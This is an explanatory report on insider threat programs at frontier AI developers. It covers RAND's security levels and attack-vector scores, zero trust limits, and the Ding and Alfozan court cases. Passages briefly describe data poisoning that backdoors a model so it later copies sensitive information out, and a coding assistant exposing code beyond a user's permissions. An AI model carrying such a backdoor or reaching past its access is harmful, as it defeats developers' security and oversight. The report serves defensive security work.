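# Insider threat programs at frontier AI developers

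## Insiders, what AI developers protect, and perimeter security

An insider threat program consists of the people, rules and tools an organization uses to prevent, detect and respond to harm that comes through authorized access. Governments and banks have long run such programs. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. They particularly need these programs because their most valuable possession is a set of computer files that can cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, and many of their staff work every day with those files or the machines that hold them. An outside attacker must first gain access, which an employee may already have, along with a legitimate reason to use it.

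### Who counts as an insider

*Defining Insider Threats*, a web page of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider broadly, as any person who has or once had authorized access to, or knowledge of, an organization's resources. The definition covers engineers and executives as well as vendors, janitors with badges and the technicians who repair the cooling. It also covers former employees, since they keep their knowledge of the organization.

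British guidance used to define "insider" more narrowly. *Reducing Insider Risk*, from the former Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), applied the word only to someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorized purposes. CPNI's successor, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), defines an insider as anyone whose access would let them cause damage, whatever their intentions. The newer definition is more useful because a company can list who has access to what, but not who means harm.

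If insiders are defined by their access, software can be an insider too. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks over many steps, and companies increasingly give these programs their own accounts. CISA revised its main insider threat guide in September 2026. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports that the new material on AI covers the deception of employees but leaves out AI systems that hold access themselves. In the same article, Rex Booth, head of security at the identity-software company SailPoint, argued that AI agents now belong among insiders. SailPoint sells tools for managing such accounts, which is a reason to discount his urgency but hardly a reason to reject his argument.

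Most insiders never harm anyone, and those who do cause harm for different reasons. Careless insiders do so unintentionally. CISA divides them into the negligent, who know a rule and ignore it (they hold a secure door for a stranger, or put off a security update), and those who make an honest mistake, such as mistyping an address and sending a confidential document to a competitor. Training may reduce negligence, but accidents will still happen, and the best an employer can do is limit the damage a single mistake can cause.

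Malicious insiders act for personal gain or out of a grievance, such as a missed promotion or bonus, or a dismissal. Some take proprietary material because they think it will help their careers. At an AI developer, the obvious example is an engineer who takes code or designs to a new employer or a start-up.

Other insiders act for an outsider who has recruited or coerced them. RAND's report on securing model weights (2024) lists bribery and extortion among the ways to reach a developer's secrets through its people. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) counted 157 insiders, or 14.0 percent of its cases, whom outsiders had recruited or induced. Overall, 21.3 percent had colluded with an outsider in some way. These figures are old and cover only cases that came to light. Recruitment by a competent foreign intelligence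 service tends to stay hidden, so the true share may well be higher at a company with secrets of interest to states.

CPNI warned that a person may seek employment in order to act against the employer, a practice RAND calls candidate placement. Checks before hiring matter most for these planted insiders because they already intend harm when they apply, whereas an employee who turns after five years had no such intention to detect at the interview.

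Finally, an attacker can take over an employee's account by stealing a password or infecting a laptop, then work under the employee's name without their knowledge. The attacker is an outsider, but the activity looks like the employee's own. RAND therefore treats account takeovers and insider threats together. Measures that reduce the risk from insiders also reduce the risk from people who impersonate them.

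All of these types can look the same to a security team. A large download at midnight might come from a thief, an employee working to a deadline, or someone using a stolen password. Booth told SecureWorld that it is very hard to tell malice from error or from a compromised account when the credentials are legitimate. The types are more useful for designing controls than for interpreting any single alert.

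### What a frontier developer protects

The first thing AI developers protect is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND focused on weights because they concentrate so much of a developer's spending. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Newer models have long overtaken both, but the gap between training and running costs is what attracts a thief. In an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the RAND report's lead author explained that the developer's monitoring no longer applies after a theft, because the thief runs the model on other machines, and that further training can remove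 the guardrails. The developer permanently loses control over what people do with the model.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better, held in code, documents and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rival that obtains them, and has the chips and engineers to use them, can improve every model it builds afterwards. A good idea may also fit in a sentence, which makes insights much smaller than a frontier model's weights, which run to terabytes.

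Training data is the text, code, images and human-written examples from which a model learns. Much of it comes from the public web or commercial suppliers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it. Someone who steals it mainly gains the work of collecting and cleaning it, though private or licensed material may also leak. Data poisoning, in which someone slips false or manipulative examples into the data, is a more serious danger than theft because the model learns from those examples.

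The integrity of a training process means that the code, data and settings used to produce a model are the ones the developer chose. Someone who tampers with a training run could weaken the model or give it a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only under conditions the attacker chose. The developer would then release a model it wrongly trusts, and might use it to help build the next one.

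Confidential plans include release dates, chip purchases, research priorities and security arrangements. If these leak, competitors can adjust to the developer's business plans before it carries them out, and attackers can learn where its security is weak.

Any of these losses may go unnoticed, because a thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place and a tampered model may pass its ordinary tests. The specialists consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of critical AI assets first in importance. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers.

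### Perimeter defense

Perimeter defense guards the boundary between outside and inside and largely trusts what is inside. In an ordinary office, a badge reader opens the front door to people with a company card, a firewall blocks connections between the company's network and the internet that the company has not allowed, and a login page checks a password and a code from the employee's phone. An employee who has passed all of these can read most of the files on the shared drive and copy them to her laptop without another check.

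Perimeter security is sensible where outsiders are the main threat, and it is cheap because securing one boundary costs less than securing each system inside it. But it depends on insiders being loyal, which malicious, recruited and planted insiders are not. It also depends on insiders being careful, and on whoever is using an account being its owner, which is false when someone logs in with a stolen password.

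The assumption of loyalty gets weaker as the number of people grows. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo imagined the head of an AI company who can name 50 employees and is 98 percent confident in each of them that he or she would not steal the weights. If all 50 can read the weights, and if each case is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of them steals is

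1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64,

or nearly two in three. The 98 percent is an illustration and comes from no measurement. Independence is a strong assumption as well: if whatever keeps one employee honest also keeps the colleagues honest, the combined risk is lower. Still, a company can trust each individual with good reason and have much less reason to trust the whole group.

The perimeter has also become harder to locate. Infosecurity Magazine reported that CISA's revised guide expands on hybrid and remote work and how each changes an organization's control over physical and digital access. Many companies have responded with zero trust, in which the system checks every request for access, wherever it comes from, instead of trusting users who are already inside. RAND calls for a basic form of zero trust even at its lowest security level and more mature forms at higher levels, so the perimeter is never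 the only defense in its scheme.

### A training cluster and the people who work on it

The most sensitive part of a frontier developer's systems inside the perimeter is the training cluster, which has many thousands of specialized chips in one or more data centers and a network fast enough to let them work as a single machine. Storage systems hold the training data, and a program called a scheduler assigns chips to jobs. A large training run can last for months, so the system regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current weights, to keep a crash from wiping out weeks of work. Sensitive copies of a model therefore exist well before the model is finished.

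Researchers write the training code, choose the data, launch experiments and study the results. Infrastructure engineers keep training runs going by replacing failed machines, moving checkpoints and repairing the network, often at short notice and with broad permissions. Administrators create accounts, grant access and manage the logs, so they may control the records that would reveal misuse. Contractors label data, test models or service the hardware. If a developer rents its computing, the cloud provider's staff run the building, the machines and some of the underlying software. CISA classes contractors and vendors as third parties, who are not members of the organization but have some access to its systems or facilities.

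These people need different kinds of access. RAND observed that most work with weights does not require permission to read and copy the whole file, because a restricted software interface can let someone use the model without copying it. Knowledge of the model's architecture, its basic design, has to be shared much more widely, with the researchers who improve it and the engineers who make it run efficiently. Developers also have to guard models outside the cluster. RAND counted five environments in which a model needs protection: training, research on trained models, the company's internal use, the public service customers reach over the internet, and installations that another organization runs for itself.

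### RAND's security levels

By 2024 several developers had published safety policies that promised to protect models in proportion to their risk, but the policies did not yet include concrete security plans. RAND offered a common scale. It defined five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, by how much skill, time and money an attacker can put into a single operation, and five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each for a system that can probably withstand an attacker with the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted both sets of definitions in 2026 and built on them, so the terms remain current. The definitions don't measure how well any company protects itself today.

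| Level | Attacker | Rough size of one operation | What the level adds that bears on insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Basic security training for new staff |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Logs of sensitive interactions, but no insiders in the threat model |
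| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer means but significant access | First insider threat program; approval by several people for sensitive actions; interfaces that hinder copying of weights |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, many of them state agencies | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Advanced insider threat program; occasional integrity tests of employees; hardware limits on output |
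| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Supervised access for everyone |

The levels are cumulative, and SL3 is the first to cover insiders. RAND stated that SL2's threat model excludes insiders and that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company could therefore follow good industry practice throughout, reach SL2, and still fall short of the benchmark's standard for protection against its own staff.

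OC3 groups insiders with crime syndicates because robust defense against either takes a comparable investment, although the specific measures only partly overlap. The insider in the OC3 definition has far fewer resources than a syndicate and relies on access alone. SL3 does not provide assurance against an employee who works for a foreign intelligence service, since the definition of OC4 includes specialists in human intelligence gathering and the backing of a state.

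All of this rests on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 people, two of them specialists in insider threats. The interviewees largely agreed about the measures for SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and split widely above that. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024 and offered the benchmarks as a guide for security teams that falls well short of a complete standard.

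The scale also measures only protection against theft of the weights, and the 2024 report set aside the integrity of the model. Some controls, such as requiring a second person to approve sensitive actions, protect against both theft and tampering. But a developer could fully meet the SL3 benchmark and still not know whether one of its engineers could plant a backdoor during training.

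## Why authorized access gets past a perimeter

An outsider who wants to steal a model's weights must reach the systems that hold them, gain an account with permission to read them, find the right files, take terabytes of data out, and stay unnoticed long enough to finish. This favors the defender, because the theft fails if any one step fails. If five independent controls each stop an intruder half the time, the intruder has about a 3 percent chance (0.5^5) of getting past all five.

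An employee whose job already takes her through the first three stages faces only two of those controls, so her chance of getting past both is 0.5^2, or 25 percent. The numbers are invented and real controls are rarely independent, but the arithmetic shows how a company can have many layers of defense against outsiders and still have few against its own staff.

### The stages of a theft

| Stage | Control that stops an outsider | Do an employee's ordinary permissions satisfy it? |
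|---|---|---|
| Reach the system | Locked buildings, firewalls and an encrypted connection for staff | Yes. The company issues the badge, the laptop and the connection |
| Gain access | Password, second login factor, and a list of who may open each resource | Yes for whatever the job requires; no for storage that needs separate approval |
| Find the asset | Secrecy about the internal layout, and alarms on wide searches | Mostly. Documentation, colleagues and daily work show where things are |
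| Take it out | Rules that block outgoing connections to unapproved destinations | Usually not for weights. An idea in someone's memory never meets the rule |
| Stay unnoticed | Alerts on unfamiliar devices, locations and activity | Partly. The activity resembles work, though the logs still record it |

How far an employee gets depends on the job. A recruiter passes the first stage and little else. An infrastructure engineer whose job is moving checkpoints passes the first three stages and has a good reason to make large copies inside the company's network.

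OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) is a rare public account of how a frontier developer protects its research systems. Staff connect to the company's systems through an encrypted virtual private network, and a cloud identity service checks for anomalous logins. Access to storage that holds model weights requires approval from several people and expires after a set time. The network blocks outgoing traffic except to destinations on a list.

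The private network and the login check let employees through by design. The approvals and the outbound rules apply to employees too, so OpenAI was not relying on a perimeter alone even in 2024. Outbound rules are also a kind of boundary, but they work against insiders because they check what leaves, whoever is sending it. OpenAI wrote the description of these controls itself and published no test results with it, though it said that an outside consultancy had tested the environment by simulated attack.

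Permission to use information differs from permission to remove it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call an acquisition unauthorized if the person had no right to transfer the information, even if her credentials were valid. Transferring it without that right is theft, but a login system checks only whether her credentials are valid, not whether she has the right.

### RAND's attack vectors and their odds

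An attack vector is a single technique that brings an attacker closer to the goal, and a real operation usually chains several together. In 2024 RAND identified 38 vectors for stealing weights and sorted them into nine categories:

- running unauthorized code on the company's machines
- compromising existing credentials, such as passwords
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the primary security system, for instance through a less secure copy
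- attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers
- nontrivial access to data or networks, which includes wiretaps
- unauthorized physical access
- supply chain attacks, which come through suppliers' software, equipment or staff
- human intelligence, which works on people through bribery, extortion and similar means

Much of this catalog describes ways to get access that some employees already have. Only five of the 38 vectors fall under human intelligence, but RAND treated insider threats as a danger across many of the categories.

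In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the 2024 report that contains the catalog, the researchers also scored how likely a single operation is to succeed with each vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 percent, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so that 5 means more than 80 percent. These are the scores that bear most on insiders:

| Vector | OC2: professionals after easy targets | OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | OC4: standard state-level operations | OC5: top-priority state operations |
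|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Additional, less secure copies of data | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The scores for bribery and extortion rise from 1 to 4 between OC2 and OC3, while the score for planting a candidate stays at 1 until the attacker has roughly the resources of a state. A company that worries mainly about organized crime should therefore focus on current staff whom an attacker might bribe or threaten. Planted employees become a serious concern once a state is interested in the company.

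RAND scored the attacks against an average technology company with SL1 security, and a frontier developer ought to be more secure than that. It counted an attack as a success if it moved the thief closer to the weights, even if he never got them. Each score reflects the actor in the category who is best at that particular attack. Because OC3 includes both syndicates and employees, no score in the table is the chance that a disgruntled engineer succeeds alone.

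Repeated attempts raise the overall chance of success. If two independent operations each have a 60 percent chance of succeeding, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4^2, or 84 percent.

The scores are rounded central estimates of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. Their views on human intelligence attacks varied widely, but RAND reported an emerging consensus that insiders are a significant risk and deserve significant effort. RAND also warned that its assessments may be too low because only some attacks become public.

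### Why a training cluster is harder to guard than an office

A company can't train or improve a model if nobody can access its weights. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* explains that researchers need the weights on research infrastructure to train new models, which exposes both the infrastructure and the credentials used to access it. Several controls that work well in an ordinary office are also ineffective against the kind of work researchers do there.

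In an office, the IT department chooses the programs and can block all others. At an AI developer, researchers write new programs every day and run them on machines close to the weights, so a list of approved software would soon be out of date. OpenAI called the security problem unique because the workloads are diverse and change fast. In 2024, it responded by limiting what each job could do and running some of the riskier jobs with extra isolation from the rest of the system.

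That answer has since become stricter. In August 2026 the trade publication SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments, for research jobs that run untrusted code or code written by a model. The change followed a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI said that it first paused the use of frontier models in research clusters for jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then examined the workloads one by one. The company acknowledged great cost and delays to its research. OpenAI was guarding against the behavior of models rather than staff, but a security team that wanted to restrict what researchers can run would also find that no single rule fits all the experiments.

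Large transfers are also hard to flag because they can be routine at an AI developer. In most offices, a transfer of several terabytes would be unusual enough to question. But a training run that saves a 2-terabyte checkpoint every hour would move 48 terabytes a day, and one extra copy would add only about 4 percent. An alarm based only on size will either go off constantly or miss the copy. The destination is more informative, because checkpoints should go to only a few places.

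Monitoring that compares people's activity with their own past is also much less useful for researchers, because their experiments change from day to day. An accountant uses the company's systems in much the same way each month, so a change in that pattern is a useful signal. A researcher may start a new project, open a code repository she has never used and request ten times her usual number of chips, all with her manager's approval.

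Fast-moving research also creates exceptions and leaves old material behind. OpenAI wrote that it sometimes has to allow exceptions to its rules, with other controls to compensate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to old checkpoints, experimental branches and abandoned repositories that may still contain sensitive work, and to the many keys and access tokens scattered through development systems. They cite an earlier finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 code submissions on the code-sharing site GitHub contain unprotected secrets. An exposed key may open a system to a colleague who isn't on its permission list.

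Finally, staff know the systems and often the monitoring. OpenAI deliberately left the details of its detection tools out of its public account, which is sensible against outsiders, but the people who build and run those tools already know the details. A company therefore shouldn't depend on controls that work only if staff don't know about them. RAND advises companies at SL3 to assume that an attacker has unexpected access or knowledge, for example as an insider, and to maintain two independent layers of security. Its SL3 benchmark also includes making staff aware that the company monitors interactions with the weights, presumably as a deterrent.

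### What zero trust checks

When someone asks to open a file or start a job, a zero trust system checks who is asking, whether the company trusts the device, and whether the rules allow this person to use this resource.

An outsider who has stolen a researcher's password might roam freely behind an old-fashioned perimeter after one login. Under zero trust, his unfamiliar laptop should fail the device check, and if it passes, he faces another check at the next resource. The same checks would let the researcher herself through if she decided to sell what she can read. Her identity is genuine, her laptop belongs to the company, and the rules allow her to read the files because she needs them for her job. The checks work correctly, but they don't test what she intends to do.

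RAND's security levels reflect this limit. RAND used CISA's scale of zero trust maturity, which runs from "Traditional" through "Initial" and "Advanced" to "Optimal", and assigned one stage to each level from SL1 to SL4. SL2 includes zero trust at the "Initial" stage, and several experts singled out zero trust as critical at that level, but SL2's threat model excludes insiders. At SL3, where the threat model includes insiders, RAND raises the zero trust stage and also calls for fewer people with access, interfaces that resist copying, and an insider threat program. These additions imply that better verification is not enough, which is an expert judgment that nobody appears to have tested by experiment. OpenAI makes a similar distinction when it describes the security of its program for partner countries. It names zero trust among its existing protections and lists insider threats separately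 as an area for further investment.

Zero trust normally comes with least privilege, the rule that each account gets only the access its present task needs. A malicious researcher can then reach much less than she could inside an open network, and each request leaves a record. This is a good reason to adopt zero trust. But most of the protection against insiders comes from giving fewer people access, and someone has to decide who those people are before any system can enforce the decision.

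Nevo's illustration of 50 employees, each of them 98 percent trustworthy, makes the difference concrete. Perfect verification of all 50 leaves the chance of at least one thief at 64 percent. If the company cuts the list to ten people, the chance falls to

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18,

again on the assumption that the cases are independent. A company that gives 500 people permission to read the weights can run an excellent zero trust system and admit all 500.

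Some systems also require a stated reason for each request, or approval from a colleague. A person can then judge whether the request makes sense, which is as close as access control gets to checking intent. The colleague may still misjudge the request or be too busy to check it.

### Weights stay put and insights travel

It helps the defender that weights are large and that a company can keep them in a few places. From SL2 upward, RAND calls for developers to store weights only on servers, so that a lost or infected laptop doesn't expose a copy. RAND focused on weights partly because they are easier to secure than a model's architecture, which is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer."

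Algorithmic insights are hard to keep inside a perimeter because researchers remember them. Outbound network rules may protect the code for a training recipe, and document-handling rules may protect the write-up, but the company has to rely on its researchers not to reveal what they remember in conversations outside work.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong connection between an insight's strategic value and how easily a company can defend it. Participants in their study said that an idea like the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Outsiders can also learn some insights by observing a company's models. They can notice that the models now reason at length before answering, although a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace.

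One estimate suggests what such knowledge is worth. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language model performance about every eight months. Over a year that comes to

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8,

which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues round to a threefold gain. At that rate, a rival who obtained a full year of another company's techniques could match its results with roughly a third of the computing power he would otherwise need. The advantage may not last, since others may find the same techniques within weeks or may take years. A company can use this in its planning. It makes little sense to impose heavy restrictions on an idea that competitors will publish next month.

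### RAND's 2026 study of algorithmic insights

In their report of July 20, 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues carried over 38 attack vectors from the work on weights and added six, for a total of 44 in the same nine categories. Most of the new vectors involve people or what others can see and hear around them.

Three of the new vectors involve watching or listening from outside the building, from inside it, or over someone's shoulder, when the workspace isn't physically private. A glimpse of a whiteboard may be enough for an attacker who needs one diagram, though it is useless for stealing terabytes of weights.

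The fourth case is former employees. Closing their accounts ends their access to the systems, but they keep what they know, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that they may not realize some of it is proprietary. The fifth is elicitation, in which someone steers an innocent-seeming conversation toward protected details. The control that fails here is the employee's own judgment about what is secret, which is hard to exercise in a field that prizes open discussion. The employee may be loyal and never learn that they disclosed anything.

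The sixth is data poisoning that gives a model a backdoor, through which it later copies sensitive information to a less protected place. Here the developer has failed to control its training data. The report also describes a more ordinary problem with AI coding assistants. An assistant that can read the company's whole codebase may suggest code to an employee who has no permission to see the original. The access rules still work for each person, but the assistant has broader permissions than the person using it.

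The experts considered human intelligence the top priority. They judged that attackers at every level, including amateurs, could use former employees, social engineering, exposed credentials and misconfigured systems, because success depends mostly on the defender's mistakes.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which match the same five classes of attacker. Each level builds on the measures for weights. A developer can aim for different levels for each asset, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. The levels are organized around compartmentalization, which means dividing knowledge into separate areas so that few people hold all of it.

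ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly ordinary good practice. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with people who need it, and the company adds exit procedures, security training and whistleblower protections. The researchers think many frontier developers may already do these things.

ISL3 is the level meant to stop insiders. The company formally classifies information by sensitivity, divides it into documented compartments with separate access lists and confidentiality agreements, and monitors what passes between them. It bans personal devices and removable storage for AI research, restricts screenshots and copying, and runs an insider threat program that monitors behavior. Employees will notice the friction, but the researchers think a company can reach ISL3 and still be recognizable, since defense contractors and other regulated businesses already maintain similar measures. OpenAI may have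 moved some way toward ISL3. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which relays a Financial Times report, describes employees as limited to projects they have specific clearance for.

At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, and the operating system enforces the division so that even an administrator in one cannot read the files of another. Opening the most sensitive insights takes two people or a team. Staff must accept travel rules, report certain relationships and work remotely only from approved places. A planted employee would still be difficult to find, but no insider should be able to collect the complete set of insights, so that employee could expose only one area of knowledge.

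At ISL5, the most protected work takes place in isolated, physically hardened buildings, and the benchmark includes on-site living quarters. Staff need government-style clearance or an equivalent, and nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments. The researchers expect some measures at ISL4 and ISL5 to need government help. They advise any company that might need these levels to start planning now, because the buildings and clearances can take years.

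This comes from a workshop in May 2025, later interviews, and a search of the literature. Twenty experts took part, ten in person. They largely agreed on the basic levels and on the importance of compartments and personnel security. Some traditional cybersecurity specialists doubted the value of shielded buildings and soundproofing, but most of the experts from the intelligence world thought them essential against states.

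Both sides of the argument over lost productivity generally accepted that strong security was needed and that it slowed work. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the slowdown for a given company. The study is more useful for describing the security than for settling that question, because only one of its 20 participants had expertise in AI research. Researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which strict compartments prevent, and a larger group of them might have judged the loss to be greater.

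## What the known cases show

Most of the evidence so far has been expert judgment about what insiders could do. The few court cases record what some insiders did, or what prosecutors and employers accuse them of doing. In the two most detailed cases, a jury convicted a Google engineer of stealing trade secrets, and an OpenAI engineer has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Neither case is about stolen model weights.

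### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputer designs

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. His job gave him access to confidential information about the company's supercomputing data centers, according to ABC News' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*. In May 2022 he began copying files from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account.

The files described the hardware and software used to train and run large AI models. They covered Google's custom AI chips, its systems of graphics chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a custom network card, according to *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the US Department of Justice's press release on the verdict. Prosecutors called one of the programs, a scheduler for the chips, the "brain" of the data centers, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *Google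 Engineer Charged With Sending AI Secrets to China* (2024), a reprint of the original charges. This design knowledge could help a rival build equipment for many models. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

News reports give different totals for what Linwei Ding took because prosecutors counted different things as the case went on. EIN Presswire's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan* gives the Justice Department's figures for the expanded charges of February 2025, and NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives the exact dates of the first and last uploads.

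| Stage of the case | Amount | Period of the uploads |
|---|---|---|
| First indictment, March 2024 | More than 500 confidential files | May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023 |
| Second indictment, February 2025 | More than 1,000 unique files | May 2022 to May 2023 |
| Evidence at trial, January 2026 | More than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets | About May 2022 to April 2023 |

Prosecutors accused Ding of uploading more than 1,000 confidential files, and at trial they presented evidence that he had stolen more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. These totals don't conflict, since one file can run to many pages. The two accounts probably give different end dates because the indictments covered all the confidential uploads, while the trial evidence concerned only the trade secrets. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales de tecnología* (2026) relays a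 Reuters count of 14,000 pages, 105 of them with trade secrets. The 105 is inconsistent with the Justice Department's 2,000 pages and may be a count of documents.

Meanwhile, around June 2022, Ding was discussing becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up that offered him about $14,800 a month. He traveled to China, joined investor meetings, and in 2023 founded his own company there, Zhisuan. Prosecutors said that he did not tell Google about his ties to either company. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, they also alleged that an intern used Ding's Google badge several times while he was in China, to make it seem that he was at the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the files from his cloud account to his own computer.

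By then the first upload was more than 18 months old, and Google had evidently not acted on it. After the arrest in March 2024, the company said that an investigation had found that he stole "numerous documents" and that it had quickly referred the case to law enforcement. Google didn't say in that statement what prompted the investigation. It could have been an alert from the company's monitoring, news of the start-up, or something else. Security teams elsewhere would learn a lot from knowing which.

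At Ding's trial, the defense argued that many Google employees and contractors could open much of the material. The jury rejected the defense's case, but wide access matters for security even if it doesn't excuse theft. If the defense was right about the access, Google was treating valuable designs as general reference material, and Ding needed no unusual permission to read them.

On January 29, 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage related to AI. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but let the trade secret convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found the evidence insufficient for a rational jury to conclude that Ding, during the months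 of the uploads, knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government.

On September 1 Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria considered too low for a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property." Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. He must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine (Business Today, *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*). He is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

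### Abdulrahman Alfozan and the OpenAI conference room

Abdulrahman Alfozan joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025 and worked on its product team. FBI agents arrested him on October 9, 2026, and prosecutors charged him with one count of using a device to intercept, or try to intercept, spoken conversations. He pleaded not guilty on November 6, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

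His job let him into the building but did not authorize him to use a particular executive conference room or join the meetings there, according to an FBI release summarized in The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder*. OpenAI used the room to discuss research, product plans, and its dealings with governments and business partners.

Prosecutors allege that he first asked an internal AI tool, between August 17 and September 16, about meeting rooms, their availability and where outside partners usually met OpenAI staff, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*. In later filings, prosecutors identified the tool as OpenAI's Codex and said he had repeatedly asked it about meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign fund. Citing the complaint, CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI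 employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that in late September someone used a chatbot account associated with his spouse to ask about building, installing and hiding an audio recorder.

On September 30, OpenAI staff doing a routine check found a recorder behind the television in the conference room, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times. The room had no camera when the recorder was put there. The company then installed one, and on October 5 it filmed Alfozan entering the room and apparently looking behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder.

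According to *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Korea Times, OpenAI said it used its models to understand the device and where it came from, and that this identified the employee who had planted it. OpenAI sells these models, and its statement included no evidence that would let an outsider check the claim. The models may well have saved time, but evidence from the camera and the bag, neither of which required AI, pointed to the same man within five days of the discovery.

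OpenAI concluded that the recorder had been in place for about two days, but prosecutors said in a November 23 filing that Alfozan had recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September and that his personal laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings. One recorder can't produce that much in two days. If both accounts are accurate, most of the recordings came from earlier occasions or other devices, and OpenAI noticed nothing for most of September. At a hearing on November 24, a prosecutor said that one of Alfozan's devices held 540 recordings, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings. Prosecutors also accuse him of photographing a confidential document with the terms of a deal between OpenAI and another company.

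In mid-October, after the arrest but with the investigation still going on, OpenAI said that it had "no indications" "at this time" that he had inappropriately accessed or exfiltrated model weights, source code or customer data. The statement does not cover the confidential plans and research ideas that people discuss aloud in an executive conference room, so the company could have lost a great deal even if the statement is correct. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had added listening from inside a building to their catalog of attack vectors in July 2026, about ten weeks before the recorder came to light.

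Prosecutors haven't established why Alfozan would have done it. In October they wrote that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both (Khaleej Times, *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case*, 2026). In November they told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. About a week later, prosecutor Nick Parker said investigators had found trade secret material on his computer. That seems hard to reconcile with the earlier statement, though possessing such material is not the same as stealing it. The defense has described him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions.

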